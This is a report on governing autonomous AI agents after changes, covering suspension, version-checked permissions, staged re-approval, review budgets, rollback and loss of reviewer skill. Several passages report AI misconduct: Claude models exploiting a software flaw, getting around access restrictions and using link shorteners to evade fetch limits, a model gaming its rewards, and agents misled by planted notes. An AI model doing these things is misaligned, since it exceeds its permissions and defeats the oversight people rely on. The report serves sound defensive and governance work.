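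Srivastava's rules allow exceptions for such cases. Each exception needs a reason, a named approver and an expiry date. It doesn't change the status of the evidence, so the record would still list the repaired agent as not shown by the bank to be reliable. People may label ordinary updates urgent, or keep renewing an exception instead of running the tests. Requiring a more senior signature for each renewal would make that harder.

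### How a suspension takes effect

Suspending an agent in a policy document doesn't stop the actions it has already set in motion. Shajari gives the example of a trading order that an agent is permitted to place under version 41 of its authority. While the order waits in a queue for a worker program to submit it, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and version 42 takes effect. A worker that treated the order as already approved would still submit it.

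In Shajari's design, the order carries the number 41, and just before it takes effect, a checkpoint compares that with the current number, 42. The numbers differ, so the checkpoint rejects the order. If policy allows a second attempt, the order must go through the whole authorisation again under version 42. The number rises whenever the agent's authority changes, whether it shrinks or grows, and otherwise stays the same.

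The prototype tested a simpler case. An agent received permission for an action under version 1. A change in conditions then reduced the agent's authority and raised the version number to 2. When the test presented the old permission to a local gateway, the gateway rejected it and the simulated broker received no calls. After an irrelevant change, the version number stayed the same and the action went ahead. The test did not queue an order, involve a real broker, or cover a change that arrives after the gateway's check but before the broker accepts the order. To guard against such a change, the broker would have to compare the version numbers in the same step as accepting the order, or offer equivalent protection.

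The refund agent can leave old permissions behind in several places. Suppose the new model starts work at 9 a.m. on 11 May and the retailer suspends the agent at 3 p.m. Refunds that the model granted in those six hours may be queued for the nightly payment run. The payment system may have cached the agent's permission, keeping a copy to avoid looking it up each time, and may keep accepting requests until that copy expires. The agent may also have delegated some tickets to a second agent, which still holds the permission it received that morning.

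A version check at the point of payment would stop the payment in each case, if every route to payment passes through the check and the checkpoint has the current version number. Where a checkpoint relies on a stored copy that may be out of date, Shajari would have it refuse the action or request a new authorisation.

The prototype keeps a single number for everything a given agent may do on someone's behalf. If the retailer used the same design, lowering the refund limit would also cancel the agent's pending permission to send a replacement kettle. This is safe but creates some unnecessary work.

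### Anthropic's suspensions in 2026

Anthropic has suspended and partly restored its own models' freedom to act. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It then paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic restarted the internal evaluations once several measures were in place, including a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to more strongly isolated environments.

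It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments stayed off until people could review them, and others until an updated classifier was ready. It restored each environment separately, so the doubtful ones did not delay the rest.

In October the company withdrew a permission more widely, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported the change, as did Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening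 services to evade limits in its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic cut off access even though it judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September.

Anthropic did not wait for serious harm before removing live web access, the permission that the instances of the behaviour had in common. Tests that don't need the live web can continue, although they reveal less about how a model would behave there. Anthropic controls its own evaluations, so it could act without breaking a promise to any customer. The same step would be much more expensive for a business that sells a service built on web access.

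### The decision to re-approve

When the new evidence is ready, someone has to decide whether the agent gets its authority back. Srivastava allows five decisions: deploy the system, restrict it to stated limits for a stated time, escalate the question to a higher authority, remediate a fault and retest, or stop. A decision to deploy or restrict must meet eight rules:

1. A named person signs the authorisation, which has a date and an expiry date. An expired authorisation counts as none.
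2. The record states which events cancel the authorisation and what monitoring would detect them.
3. Nobody may deploy a system if tests have refuted an important claim about it, or have refuted or failed to settle an absolute prohibition. For a claim about a failure rate, the organisation sets the acceptable rate before testing, and the upper confidence bound must not exceed it.
4. Nobody may deploy a system while a claim about a high-consequence outcome, meaning a severe or irreversible one, remains unresolved.
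5. A restriction states its scope, duration, exposure limit and the population it covers. If tests have refuted or failed to settle a claim about a high-consequence outcome, a proven control outside the model must also prevent that outcome from reaching people.
6. A safeguard counts only if there is evidence that it works, and limits on authority must operate outside the model.
7. Where a high-consequence outcome is possible, some evidence must come from outside the team that builds or runs the system. The approver can't be the person responsible for the evaluation or for the business, and security and privacy questions need specialist assessments.
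8. The record gives the remaining risk as an upper bound, or states that nobody could estimate it. It never treats the risk as zero by default, and buying insurance does not count as reducing harm.

The third and fourth rules prevent an unanswered question from counting as a pass. Without them, a team that ran out of time before testing the new model against planted notes could report that it had found no problem. OpenAI applied the same principle to monitoring after its models' cyberattack in July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new tools pause a model automatically if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes.

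People can still make the wrong decision. Anthropic required every repaired training environment to pass a new certification before reuse, but it found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

The fifth rule corrects the common mistake of relying on a pilot's small size to prevent harm. In Srivastava's invented pilot, two servers that the model couldn't override, both of which had passed independent tests, protected against over-limit refunds and leaked account data. Limiting the pilot to 5% of tickets only reduced how many customers a fault could reach.

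If the retailer had listed "a planted note cannot override the refund policy" among its important claims, the three notes that misled the agent in March would have refuted it, and the third rule would have allowed only a restricted approval. A team could avoid that restriction by leaving the claim off the list. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules check the record and that a record can satisfy all eight while describing an unsafe system.

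The seventh rule's separation of roles is worth copying even when mistakes can be reversed, as with most refunds. The manager who signs the refund agent's authorisation should have had no part in changing the server or running the replays, and should not depend on the agent to meet a target for answered tickets. Srivastava suggests that authorisation expire after at most 90 days for systems that need the closest monitoring and after at most a year for others, though these defaults are not based on data. The invented pilot's authorisation ends early after the version changes described earlier, a completed over-limit refund or a failed monitoring drill.

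### Certificates from an outside body

Under Srivastava's rules, the organisation that uses an agent approves it. Feng and colleagues proposed in 2025 that outside bodies, such as government agencies or non-profit evaluators, issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. To get one, the developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent will behave at the stated level and no higher. The outside body then runs private tests.

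A change to the agent or its surroundings can invalidate the certificate. For example, a new tool that edits a database creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval. The developer then has to repeat the procedure, though the outside body may speed it up if the update is minor and the body has already approved a similar case.

Outside testing would be more independent than testing a retailer could easily arrange for itself, and many customers could rely on the same certificate. The certificate might show that an agent always asks before it pays, but not that its refund decisions are correct or that a limit of 100 dollars is sensible, so the retailer would still need its own approval process. Retesting could also cause delays, because an outside body would have to repeat it for each agent whenever a supplier changed the underlying model. The proposal doesn't estimate how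 long that would take.

### Restoring the refund agent in stages

The retailer has repaired its server, and the new model has passed the replays. Moving straight back to full autonomy would expose customers to everything that replays can't test, so the retailer restores authority in four stages. The figures are invented, like the rest of the example:

| Stage | Conditions for entry | Conditions for moving up | What ends the stage early |
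|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: staff decide every ticket, and the agent's decisions have no effect | The agent has passed all replays of past incidents, and staff can handle every ticket | At most 16 wrong decisions in 500 tickets, and no forbidden action | A forbidden action sends the agent back to testing |
| Action with approval: the agent proposes refunds, and a person approves each one before payment | The manager signs, and reviewers can see the order and the policy | Another 500 tickets within the same error limit, and reviewers catch at least 27 of 30 planted mistakes | A forbidden action, or too many errors, returns it to shadow running |
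| Low limits: the agent pays up to 25 dollars per order and 200 dollars a day by itself | The manager signs, the server enforces the new limits, and a drill shows that staff can stop the agent | 30 days with no forbidden action, and errors within the limit in a daily sample | A forbidden action, a failed drill or a rise in errors returns it to approval |
| Full limits: 100 dollars per order and 2,000 dollars a day | The manager signs a new 90-day approval | None, as this is the highest authority on offer | Expiry, a new version of a component, an over-limit payment or a failed drill |

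The upper bound on the error rate stays below 5% only if there are no more than 16 errors in 500. In shadow running, staff should decide each ticket before they see the agent's answer, because otherwise they may just agree with it. Staff can also be wrong, so someone has to judge the disagreements and, as with replays, a sample of the agreements.

Action with approval protects customers only if reviewers check the proposals, so the retailer plants wrong ones among the real ones. Srivastava likewise gives no credit for human oversight until someone has measured it with deliberate errors at a realistic workload. Each approval must also cover a specific action. In Shajari's design, a permission can include a fingerprint of key details, such as the amount and the recipient, so that an approval for 40 dollars can't be used for 400. The prototype does not include this feature.

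Low limits reduce the possible loss from 2,000 dollars a day to 200, but the agent then decides only smaller refunds alone. A month of correct 20-dollar refunds is weak evidence that it will decide 90-dollar ones correctly. The agent therefore keeps proposing the larger refunds for approval during this stage, and the retailer counts those results before it restores the full limits.

*Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for scripts that take over repeated tasks from an agent's slower reasoning. A new script first runs in shadow. It then handles part of the live work, and a statistical test checks that it is not worse than the existing method by more than a preset margin. Finally, a person examines what would change and decides. The retailer could run a similar live comparison by sending a random half of the small refunds to staff and comparing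 complaint and correction rates.

The process is slow. If the replays finish on 18 May, shadow running lasts until 27 May, action with approval until 5 June and low limits until 5 July. By then the March approval would have expired. If the supplier released a major new model every eight weeks, the agent would never regain full authority. The retailer could shorten the stages for minor updates, as Feng and colleagues suggest for certificates. It might also decide that two weeks at low limits are enough for an agent that can lose at most 2,000 dollars a day.

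### Why only increases need approval

In the table, the manager signs before each increase in the agent's power to act, but no signature is needed for a reduction. Weber and Taneja's design has the same asymmetry. A failed check, a lasting disagreement with the shadow version or a person's decision can return work to the slower method without any authorisation. Every promotion needs a human decision, and the agent never sets its own autonomy.

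The reason is that wrongly raising an agent's limits can do more harm than wrongly cutting them. If a monitor wrongly cuts the refund agent's limits, staff approve some extra refunds until someone restores them. With wrongly raised limits, the agent can make payments that the retailer may never recover. Requiring a signature for a reduction would also let the agent keep its old authority until the manager signed.

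If reducing an agent's authority requires no approval, anyone who can trigger a reduction can disrupt the service. An attacker might set off false alarms until the retailer's staff have more tickets than they can handle, or might do so specifically to get the bank's fraud-blocking agent suspended. The bank should log every reduction with its cause and have a tested substitute ready, so that fraud protection continues when the agent's authority is reduced.

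### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback, or returning to an earlier configuration, is often the quickest response to a bad change, but it works only if the earlier version still runs. Before considering any new script, Weber and Taneja therefore check that the fallback still works with its recorded model, prompt, tools and document sources. If it doesn't, the promotion stops until someone repairs the fallback. This slower method still handles unusual cases every day, so a failure in it is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

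The retailer can't roll back the model on 11 May unless its supplier still offers the old one. It can restore version 12 of its prompt or the old server rules, but either step would create another combination of model, prompt and rules that it may never have tested. If the change was a security fix, rolling it back would bring back the vulnerability.

Even a perfect rollback restores only the configuration. Suppose the new model had worked unsupervised for a week before the retailer noticed that it split refunds. Going back to the old model would not recover the money or withdraw the messages the agent had sent to customers. Orders it had wrongly marked as refunded would stay marked, and the old model would treat those entries as correct. Someone would have to go through about 385 tickets, correct the records, pay the customers whom the agent had wrongly refused, and decide whether to ask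 for any money back. These corrections are much easier if the retailer knows exactly when the new model took over and has kept a log of every action since.

Memory can carry a fault forward in the same way. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that rewrites its own instructions. Contaminated test tasks led it to add a standing instruction to skip the check that a website is genuine. Because later versions inherited this instruction, they wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

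If the refund agent kept notes between tickets, the retailer would have to restore the model and either restore the notes from before the change or inspect every note written since. It would also have to remove whatever caused the fault. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had learned to game its rewards. The company resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned to do this, and changed the training environments so that the model would not learn it again.

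## What institutions can do when they cannot check every change

On the timetable above, the retailer needs about eight weeks to restore one agent after one change. An institution with more agents may face dozens of changes a month, and its reviewers may not have time to examine them all.

Suppose a bank runs twelve autonomous agents, and each one changes three times a month. After every change, the bank replays 300 past cases. In 8% of them the result differs from before, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to judge each difference:

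12 agents × 3 changes × 300 cases × 8% × 15 minutes = 216 hours a month

The bank's qualified reviewers have 120 hours a month. Each change produces 24 differences, which take six hours to review, so they can properly check 20 of the 36 changes. At this rate, 16 more changes go unchecked every month, and after three months the backlog is 288 hours. By then, newer versions will have replaced many of those still waiting for review, and some agents will have run only unchecked versions for all three months.

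### What each response costs

The bank has several ways to bring the work and the hours together. These figures are invented too:

| Response | Applied to the bank | Hours of checking | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the authority of unchecked agents | Six agents stay autonomous; people approve what the other six do | 108 | Staff time for approvals |
| Combine changes | One release a month for each agent | 72 to 216 | Faults are harder to trace |
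| Delay changes and keep the old versions | Accept 20 changes, hold back 16 | 120 | Missed improvements and repairs |
| Replay fewer cases | 166 cases for each change | About 120 | Weaker claims |
| Automate the first pass | Software clears 60% of differences; people audit a tenth of those | About 99 | Regressions that the software clears by mistake |
| Add reviewers | Hire for the missing 96 hours | 216 | Pay and training |
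| Stop the use | Retire six agents | 108 | People take the work back, or nobody does it |

Lowering an agent's authority can take more staff time than it saves, because people must then approve its actions. If each of the six agents handles 55 requests a day, as the refund agent does, and an approval takes five minutes, the bank needs about 825 hours of approvals a month to save 108 hours of checking. The bank saves time only with agents that act fewer than about seven times a day. Lowering authority may still be the right choice, because ordinary staff can approve a refund, while few people can judge a regression. A narrower restriction, such as requiring approval only for refunds over 25 dollars, would need far fewer approvals.

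Combining changes saves the most time when much of the 8% is random variation between runs, because the bank then reviews that variation once a month instead of three times. If a combined release still differed in 8% of cases, the work would fall to 72 hours. If each of the three changes affected different cases, the release would differ in 24% of them and the bank would save no time. The plan takes no more than 120 hours as long as a release alters no more than 40 of the 300 results.

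Releasing several changes together makes faults harder to trace. Suppose the bank's fee-refund agent gets a new model, a new prompt and a new refund interface on the same day, and then refuses twelve refunds that it used to grant. Reviewers won't know which change is responsible. They can undo one change at a time and rerun the twelve cases, but the results will be confusing if two of the changes cause the fault only in combination. Until they find the cause, the bank must either withdraw all three changes, including any that were useful, or accept the refusals. One change can also hide a fault in another. If the new prompt corrects a mistake that the new model makes, the mistake may return when someone edits the prompt months later. A sensible compromise is to group small edits and release each new model alone.

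The bank can hold back only the changes it controls. If suppliers force one model change on each agent every month, those twelve changes take 72 hours to check, which leaves time for eight of the other 24.

If the bank replays 166 cases instead of 300, a clean result rules out only failure rates above 1.8%, rather than above 1%. With this weaker evidence, the bank should approve something smaller, such as a lower payment limit, rather than renew the old approval. But because the expense comes from judging differences rather than running cases, it would do better to replay all 300. Reviewers could then judge every forbidden action and a random sample of the other differences.

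Software can clear differences that plainly don't matter, such as reading the policy before looking up the order. At a 60% clearance rate, it would clear about 518 differences a month. If 2% of those were real regressions, about ten would get through, and an audit of one in ten cleared differences would find about one of them. *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends running the automated tests before anyone reviews a change, so that reviewers spend no time on versions that fail. If six versions a month failed, the bank would save 36 hours of review.

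Hiring is the simplest remedy, since 96 hours is less than one person's full-time work. But the bank will have to keep hiring as it adds agents. If it doubles them to 24, it will need 432 hours of checking, and each new reviewer takes up the existing reviewers' time while learning. Some agents aren't worth the time they take to check. If an agent saves staff 15 hours a month but needs 18 hours of checking, the bank loses time even if the agent never makes a mistake.

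### Han's ceiling on authority

Han argues that an institution in this position has a limit on how much authority it can defend. The argument starts from the shortfall introduced earlier:

G = max(0, ρ(A) − V)

The gap closes only when the verification that the records allow, V, reaches the level required for the authority, ρ(A). A better model does not by itself raise V. Han therefore predicts that as models improve, the authority institutions grant will level off at a point set by verification, and that this point will be lower where the stakes are higher.

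An institution can close a gap in three ways. It can reduce what the agent does alone, for example by having a person approve large loans. It can keep records that faithfully show why the agent acted, including the applicant's details, what its tools returned and whatever one agent passed to another. Or it can preserve the exact model, data and configuration so that someone can rerun the decision. A bank that rents its model usually can't preserve it, in which case Han advises delegating less or running a model locally.

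Han also expresses the gap in bits of information, but points out that an institution could store as many bits as the formula requires and still be unable to reconstruct a decision, because the bits might concern something else. Years of server response times, for example, would not explain why a loan was denied. A missing record at any step also limits what the institution can reconstruct. If a credit agent relies on an income check by another firm that keeps no record, better logs at the bank won't show how that check was done.

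Han's V concerns records, while the bank with twelve agents lacks enough hours for review. Institutions need both, because even a complete log of 36 changes cannot justify approval until someone competent has read it.

The ceiling is a theory, and Han's experiments tested only whether systems could repeat decisions. They did not measure explainability or how much authority institutions grant. Han proposes testing the prediction by checking whether approvals by banks' model-risk committees follow technical capability when verification capacity is held constant. If committees kept granting more authority to more capable agents whose records were no better, the prediction would be wrong. That would not show whether those grants were defensible, because a committee can approve more than it can justify. The test would need a way to compare verification capacity between banks, which nobody yet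 has.

### Approving everything in haste

The bank could avoid all these choices by working faster. Its 120 hours would allow 8 minutes and 20 seconds for each of the 864 differences, about half the time a proper judgement takes. The month's record would still show 36 checked changes and no backlog.

Hurried reviews of every change can find more faults than careful reviews of only some. Suppose every change contains one real regression, and a careful review always finds it. Careful reviews of 20 changes find 20 regressions, while hurried reviews of all 36 find more if reviewers notice at least 56% of them. At 60%, they would find about 22 and miss 14. Those 14 faulty versions would then hold full authority, and nobody would know which they were. Careful reviews would leave 16 faulty versions, but the bank would know which ones it hadn't checked and could restrict them.

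AWS warns that requiring a person to approve every change creates a bottleneck and tempts teams to skip approval. Its guidance sorts changes into three tiers. Minor wording and logging changes need only automated tests, new tool integrations need both automated tests and a colleague's review, and new models or more autonomy need approval from both a technical lead and a business owner. If 16 of the bank's 36 changes belong in the lowest tier, the shortage disappears.

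As with R-BED's impact table, the weakness is that someone has to choose the tier before knowing the change's effect. The guidance also suggests approving low-risk changes automatically when an approver doesn't respond in time, and passing higher-risk ones to a backup. That keeps work moving, but it gives a team with a deadline a reason to call its change low-risk. Srivastava takes the stricter view that when reviewers are overloaded, the decision should go to a higher authority, because a signal doesn't count as monitored until someone has reviewed it.

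### Why a reasonable worker may check too little

People can hurry for perfectly sound reasons of their own. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI system, and who decides how much effort to spend on checking the result. On finding an error, the worker redoes the task. The chance that a delegated task ends well is

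p_a + (1 − p_a) φ(s) p_w

where p_a is the AI system's chance of being right, p_w is the worker's, and φ(s) is the chance that checking with effort s reveals an error. The worker weighs success and failure against the effort. The institution does the same, but it has more at stake in the outcome and bears only part of the effort.

The paper's illustrative values give these results for a worker who needs two units of effort to do the task by hand:

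| What the worker does | Success rate | Value to the worker | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, with good skill at finding errors | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

Workers who are good at finding errors will check, and everyone gains. For workers who are bad at it, checking takes more effort than it is worth to them, so their best choice is to delegate without checking, even though they are not lazy and judge the AI system's accuracy correctly. They gain 0.6 and the institution loses 2.0.

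Workers can shift to delegation suddenly. In the basic model, delegating half the tasks is never the best choice, so a worker who is poor at finding errors goes from delegating none to delegating all of them once the effort of working by hand rises above 1.4 units. A better AI system can make matters worse, because more such workers delegate to it while it is still less accurate than they are.

One extension of the model adds a time limit, which can rule out working by hand or checking thoroughly and so push people towards light checks or none. The bank's reviewers would face that pressure, since they have eight minutes for a judgement that takes 15. In another extension, the institution rewards the checking it can observe, and more workers check as a result. The bank would have to choose carefully what to reward, because rewarding the number of changes cleared encourages haste, and people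 can build up minutes by leaving a file open. Credit for finding planted mistakes is harder to earn without checking.

There is little evidence for the model. Huang and colleagues fitted its quantities to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. With the AI system's output, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. This fits the theory, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model, not as a validation. The model also describes people who use AI for their own tasks, so it applies to reviewers of changes only by analogy.

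### Which changes to check first

If the bank can check only 20 changes, it needs a rule for choosing them. Srivastava offers one for monitoring that can also be used for changes. The organisation assigns every possible route to harm to one of four tiers, based on five judgements: how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, how well the organisation has tested the controls, whether the evidence is current, and whether staff would notice before the harm set in. It chooses the tier by going down a list of rules and applying the first one that fits, without scores or weights.

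A route goes into the top tier if its possible harm is in the upper two of four severity classes and its controls, evidence or detection is weak. Outdated evidence alone is enough, so any change that undermines a loan agent's tests puts that agent at the front of the queue. Severity means the harm that could happen without the controls, so a team can't argue for a lower priority by pointing to a safeguard.

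When the work exceeds the capacity, the order is tier, then severity, then exposure, then an arbitrary identifier to break ties. Part of the capacity stays in reserve for audits that the organisation draws at random, regardless of tier. Suppose the bank reserves a tenth of its 120 hours, which pays for two audits, and the draw happens to fall on one change in tier 3 and one in tier 4:

| Tier | Changes this month | Checked in order | Checked by random audit | Unchecked |
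|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: loans and account closures | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: fraud holds | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: fee refunds and disputes | 12 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 4: sorting and drafting | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The audits are meant to catch mistakes in the ranking. Without them, nobody would find the faults in an agent wrongly placed in tier 4, and the lack of reported faults would seem to confirm the ranking. Srivastava treats silence from an unmonitored source as an unresolved question, never as evidence of safety. At two audits a month, an agent in tier 4 would be audited only about once every six months.

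The bank lists the 16 unchecked changes for its governance committee and keeps each one in its tier. For each change, the committee must choose between keeping the old version, giving the AI less authority, and paying for more checking. The retest deadlines described earlier limit how long it can delay. If the bank instead moved the eight refund and dispute changes down to tier 4, where it expects less checking, the plan would look complete and nobody would have grounds to ask for another reviewer.

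A fixed order is hard to manipulate, but it doesn't account for how long each check takes. One loan change that takes 30 hours to check would displace five refund changes that take six hours each, even if the five together could do more harm. Srivastava hypothesizes that prioritizing checks by consequence prevents more harm than checking everything equally or focusing on the most frequent faults, but nobody has tested this.

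### Budgeting the checks before making the changes

Besides ranking the changes that have already arrived, an institution can limit how many arrive. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that share their work with AI systems, would do this through planning. When a team plans its next few weeks, it estimates the work of checking each task as well as doing it. If there isn't enough time for the checks, "the plan is adjusted, not the validation". For work that a person must review in full before delivery, Bara suggests setting aside 30% to 60% of the total effort for the review.

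If the team still lacks the hours to check changes, the AI system's autonomy drops at once, which is nearly the opposite of approving a change because nobody answered in time. Any team member can trigger the drop without permission. Raising autonomy again takes at least three, five or eight successful rounds of work, depending on the level.

The bank might keep 24 of its 120 hours for suppliers' changes and urgent fixes, and plan 16 changes of its own. An engineer who wanted a seventeenth would have to persuade a colleague to give one up. They would have that discussion before anyone had built the change or promised it to a customer. The people asking for changes would also see how much time the checks take, which is easy to overlook when software can write a new prompt in seconds.

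Estimates will sometimes be wrong. A change that alters 20% of the results takes 15 hours to check instead of six. Suppliers' changes also tend to come together. If all twelve agents run on one supplier's model, a new version creates 72 hours of work in a week when the reviewers have about 28. Dependence on a shared supplier is common in American mortgage lending. In 24.4 million applications from 2019 to 2023, Han found that two automated underwriting systems handled between 78% and 90% of automated credit decisions each year, and that more than a third of lenders sent over 99% of theirs through one provider. Many lenders could therefore face the same update at once, but the data don't record when the systems changed, so they can't show whether any lender was overwhelmed. A bank whose agents depend on one supplier should decide beforehand which agents will need a person's approval when an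 update creates more work than its reviewers can do.

Nobody has yet tested the framework in a field study. Bara describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates and accepts that some teams will ignore the framework under pressure.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Some developers now limit how quickly they put a new version to use. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable models that then do the same. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that such waits would keep the process from "accelerating out of control". He recommended 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.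 He added that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately.

The reasons given for the wait do not include a shortage of people to check the model, so its purpose differs from that of a bank's decision to hold back 16 changes, although both give people more time to find a fault before they rely on a new version. A separate decision by Anthropic, to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, is closer to the bank's problem. The Straits Times reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

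*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes the general argument for a slower pace. It holds that the risks of AI depend on how carefully people build it, that progress has sped up, and that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

The time gained by a waiting period depends on what people do during it. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in a forecasting model of AI progress. A 14-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 37 days in total, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The effect was small because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly behind. The forecasting model is speculative, but the same problem applies to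 a bank that holds back its newest agent while it keeps changing the other eleven, which hardly reduces its reviewers' work.

Two other proposals are more specific about how to use the time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes barring a developer from using a new version for anything except safety tests until a fixed number of days after it filed the version's fingerprint with an auditor. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some faults appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together. In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument for starting the clock only when the public gets the model. Patel considers public release less dangerous than letting a model build its successor, so he argues that a developer afraid to release a model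 shouldn't let it build the next one. Public use would also reveal faults that the company's own testers missed, though some customers would suffer from them first.

### When the older version is less safe

Delaying an update keeps the older version in use, and that version has faults too. It may follow planted notes that the newer version ignores. If the update fixes a security flaw, the danger can grow during the delay, because attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw.

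Suppose the refund agent handles about 1,670 requests a month and gets 3% of them wrong, or about 50. Early results suggest a 19 in 20 chance that the new version is wrong only 2% of the time, and a 1 in 20 chance that it has a hidden fault and is wrong 10% of the time. On average, the new version would make about 40 wrong decisions in its first month. Waiting a month for a full check would lead to about ten more errors on average than switching at once.

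That average is a fair guide for small refunds, which the retailer can correct, and it favours the switch. It is a poor guide for an agent that denies loans, because the hidden fault would produce 167 wrong decisions in a month and some of those applicants could never recover what they lost. The estimate of 19 in 20 is also the least reliable number in the calculation, because nobody has properly checked the version it describes. People who want the new version will tend to set the estimate too high.

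annawang would let an auditor release one named version early to deal with a specific emergency, such as a repaired model that could counter a harmful one already causing damage. This resembles the exception for urgent security fixes described earlier. For less urgent cases a bank could move a change up the queue when the current version is known to be doing harm, a factor that Srivastava's order leaves out.

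Holding back updates also leaves more work for later. A bank that skips six monthly updates and then installs the latest version gets six months of changes at once. More of its replayed cases will produce different results, reviewers will find it harder to tell which change caused a fault, and the bank may be unable to return to the version it last checked.

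## How verification capacity is lost and maintained

The bank's 120 hours of review a month are useful only if the reviewers can recognise a regression. Verification capacity is the ability to detect a specified error in time to prevent harm, and the power to act on it. Srivastava names five things a person needs to intervene effectively: information, time, competence, authority and independence. A reviewer who notices that an agent is splitting refunds but can't stop the payment run has only some of them.

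Headcount does not measure verification capacity. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, its submissions rose by 60% and its list of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%. Submissions per area chair therefore went up from 11.6 to 14.1. A bank that hires more people to read replay results could likewise run short of people able to settle disagreements about them.

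### How a better checker can leave people less skilled

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes becomes unavailable. At the bank, the checker could be the software that clears 60% of the replay differences. It might go offline, or a change to the agents might produce cases it was never tested on.

In the model, evidence from three sources adds up:

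E = B + K + C

B is what people could tell without special training, K is the reviewers' skill, and C is what the checker adds, which is zero when the checker fails. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of correct work, they detect a share Φ(√E − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x.

Extra reviewer skill raises detection very little when a strong checker already finds nearly everything. If reviewers have little skill (K = 0.48) and training adds one unit, detection rises by about 10 percentage points with the paper's weakest checker and by 0.2 points with its strongest. With no checker, it would rise by about 16 points, but the organisation gets that benefit only during a checker failure.

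The organisation weighs the cost of practice and training against the harm from missed errors. As the checker improves, the last unit of skill no longer pays for itself, so the organisation maintains less of it. Gan and Gan simulate this for three checkers, each of which fails after a long period of normal operation:

| Checker | Routine practice kept | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
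|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model with illustrative parameters, not from measurements. The simulated organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full consequences of every missed error, so it is not being careless. Its choice is reasonable on average, because over a long period it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the weakest.

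Those averages assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. At the bank, one supplier's update could disable the checker and introduce regressions into the agents on the same day. Setting a minimum share of errors that staff must detect whenever the checker fails protects against this better than an average does. In the simulation, a minimum of half of all errors does not raise the organisation's costs with the two weaker checkers, but raises them by about 15% with the strongest.

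Reviewers can also become more suspicious during an interruption. If they wrongly flag 20% of correct work instead of 5%, the detection rate with the least skilled staff rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. The bank would then hold up many harmless changes until someone could look at them again.

The result depends on the checker substituting for human skill. Some tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable, and improving one could give an organisation a reason to train people more. Gan and Gan also accept that designed exercises might cheaply replace the lost practice. They propose testing the mechanism by introducing a checker to different teams in random order and measuring how well each team works without it, but nobody has run that study.

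### Why retraining after a change comes too late

An organisation that lets skill decline might plan to retrain people when it needs them. Suppose the bank needs skill of 1 to meet its detection target without the checker. It loses 10% of its skill each period, and training begun when the checker fails first has an effect four periods later. If the bank starts with exactly 1, it falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training helps. To remain at 1 or above throughout, it must start with

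1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

More generally, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to take effect, the starting stock must be at least the requirement divided by q^(L−1). With an eight-period delay, the bank would need a starting stock of 2.09.

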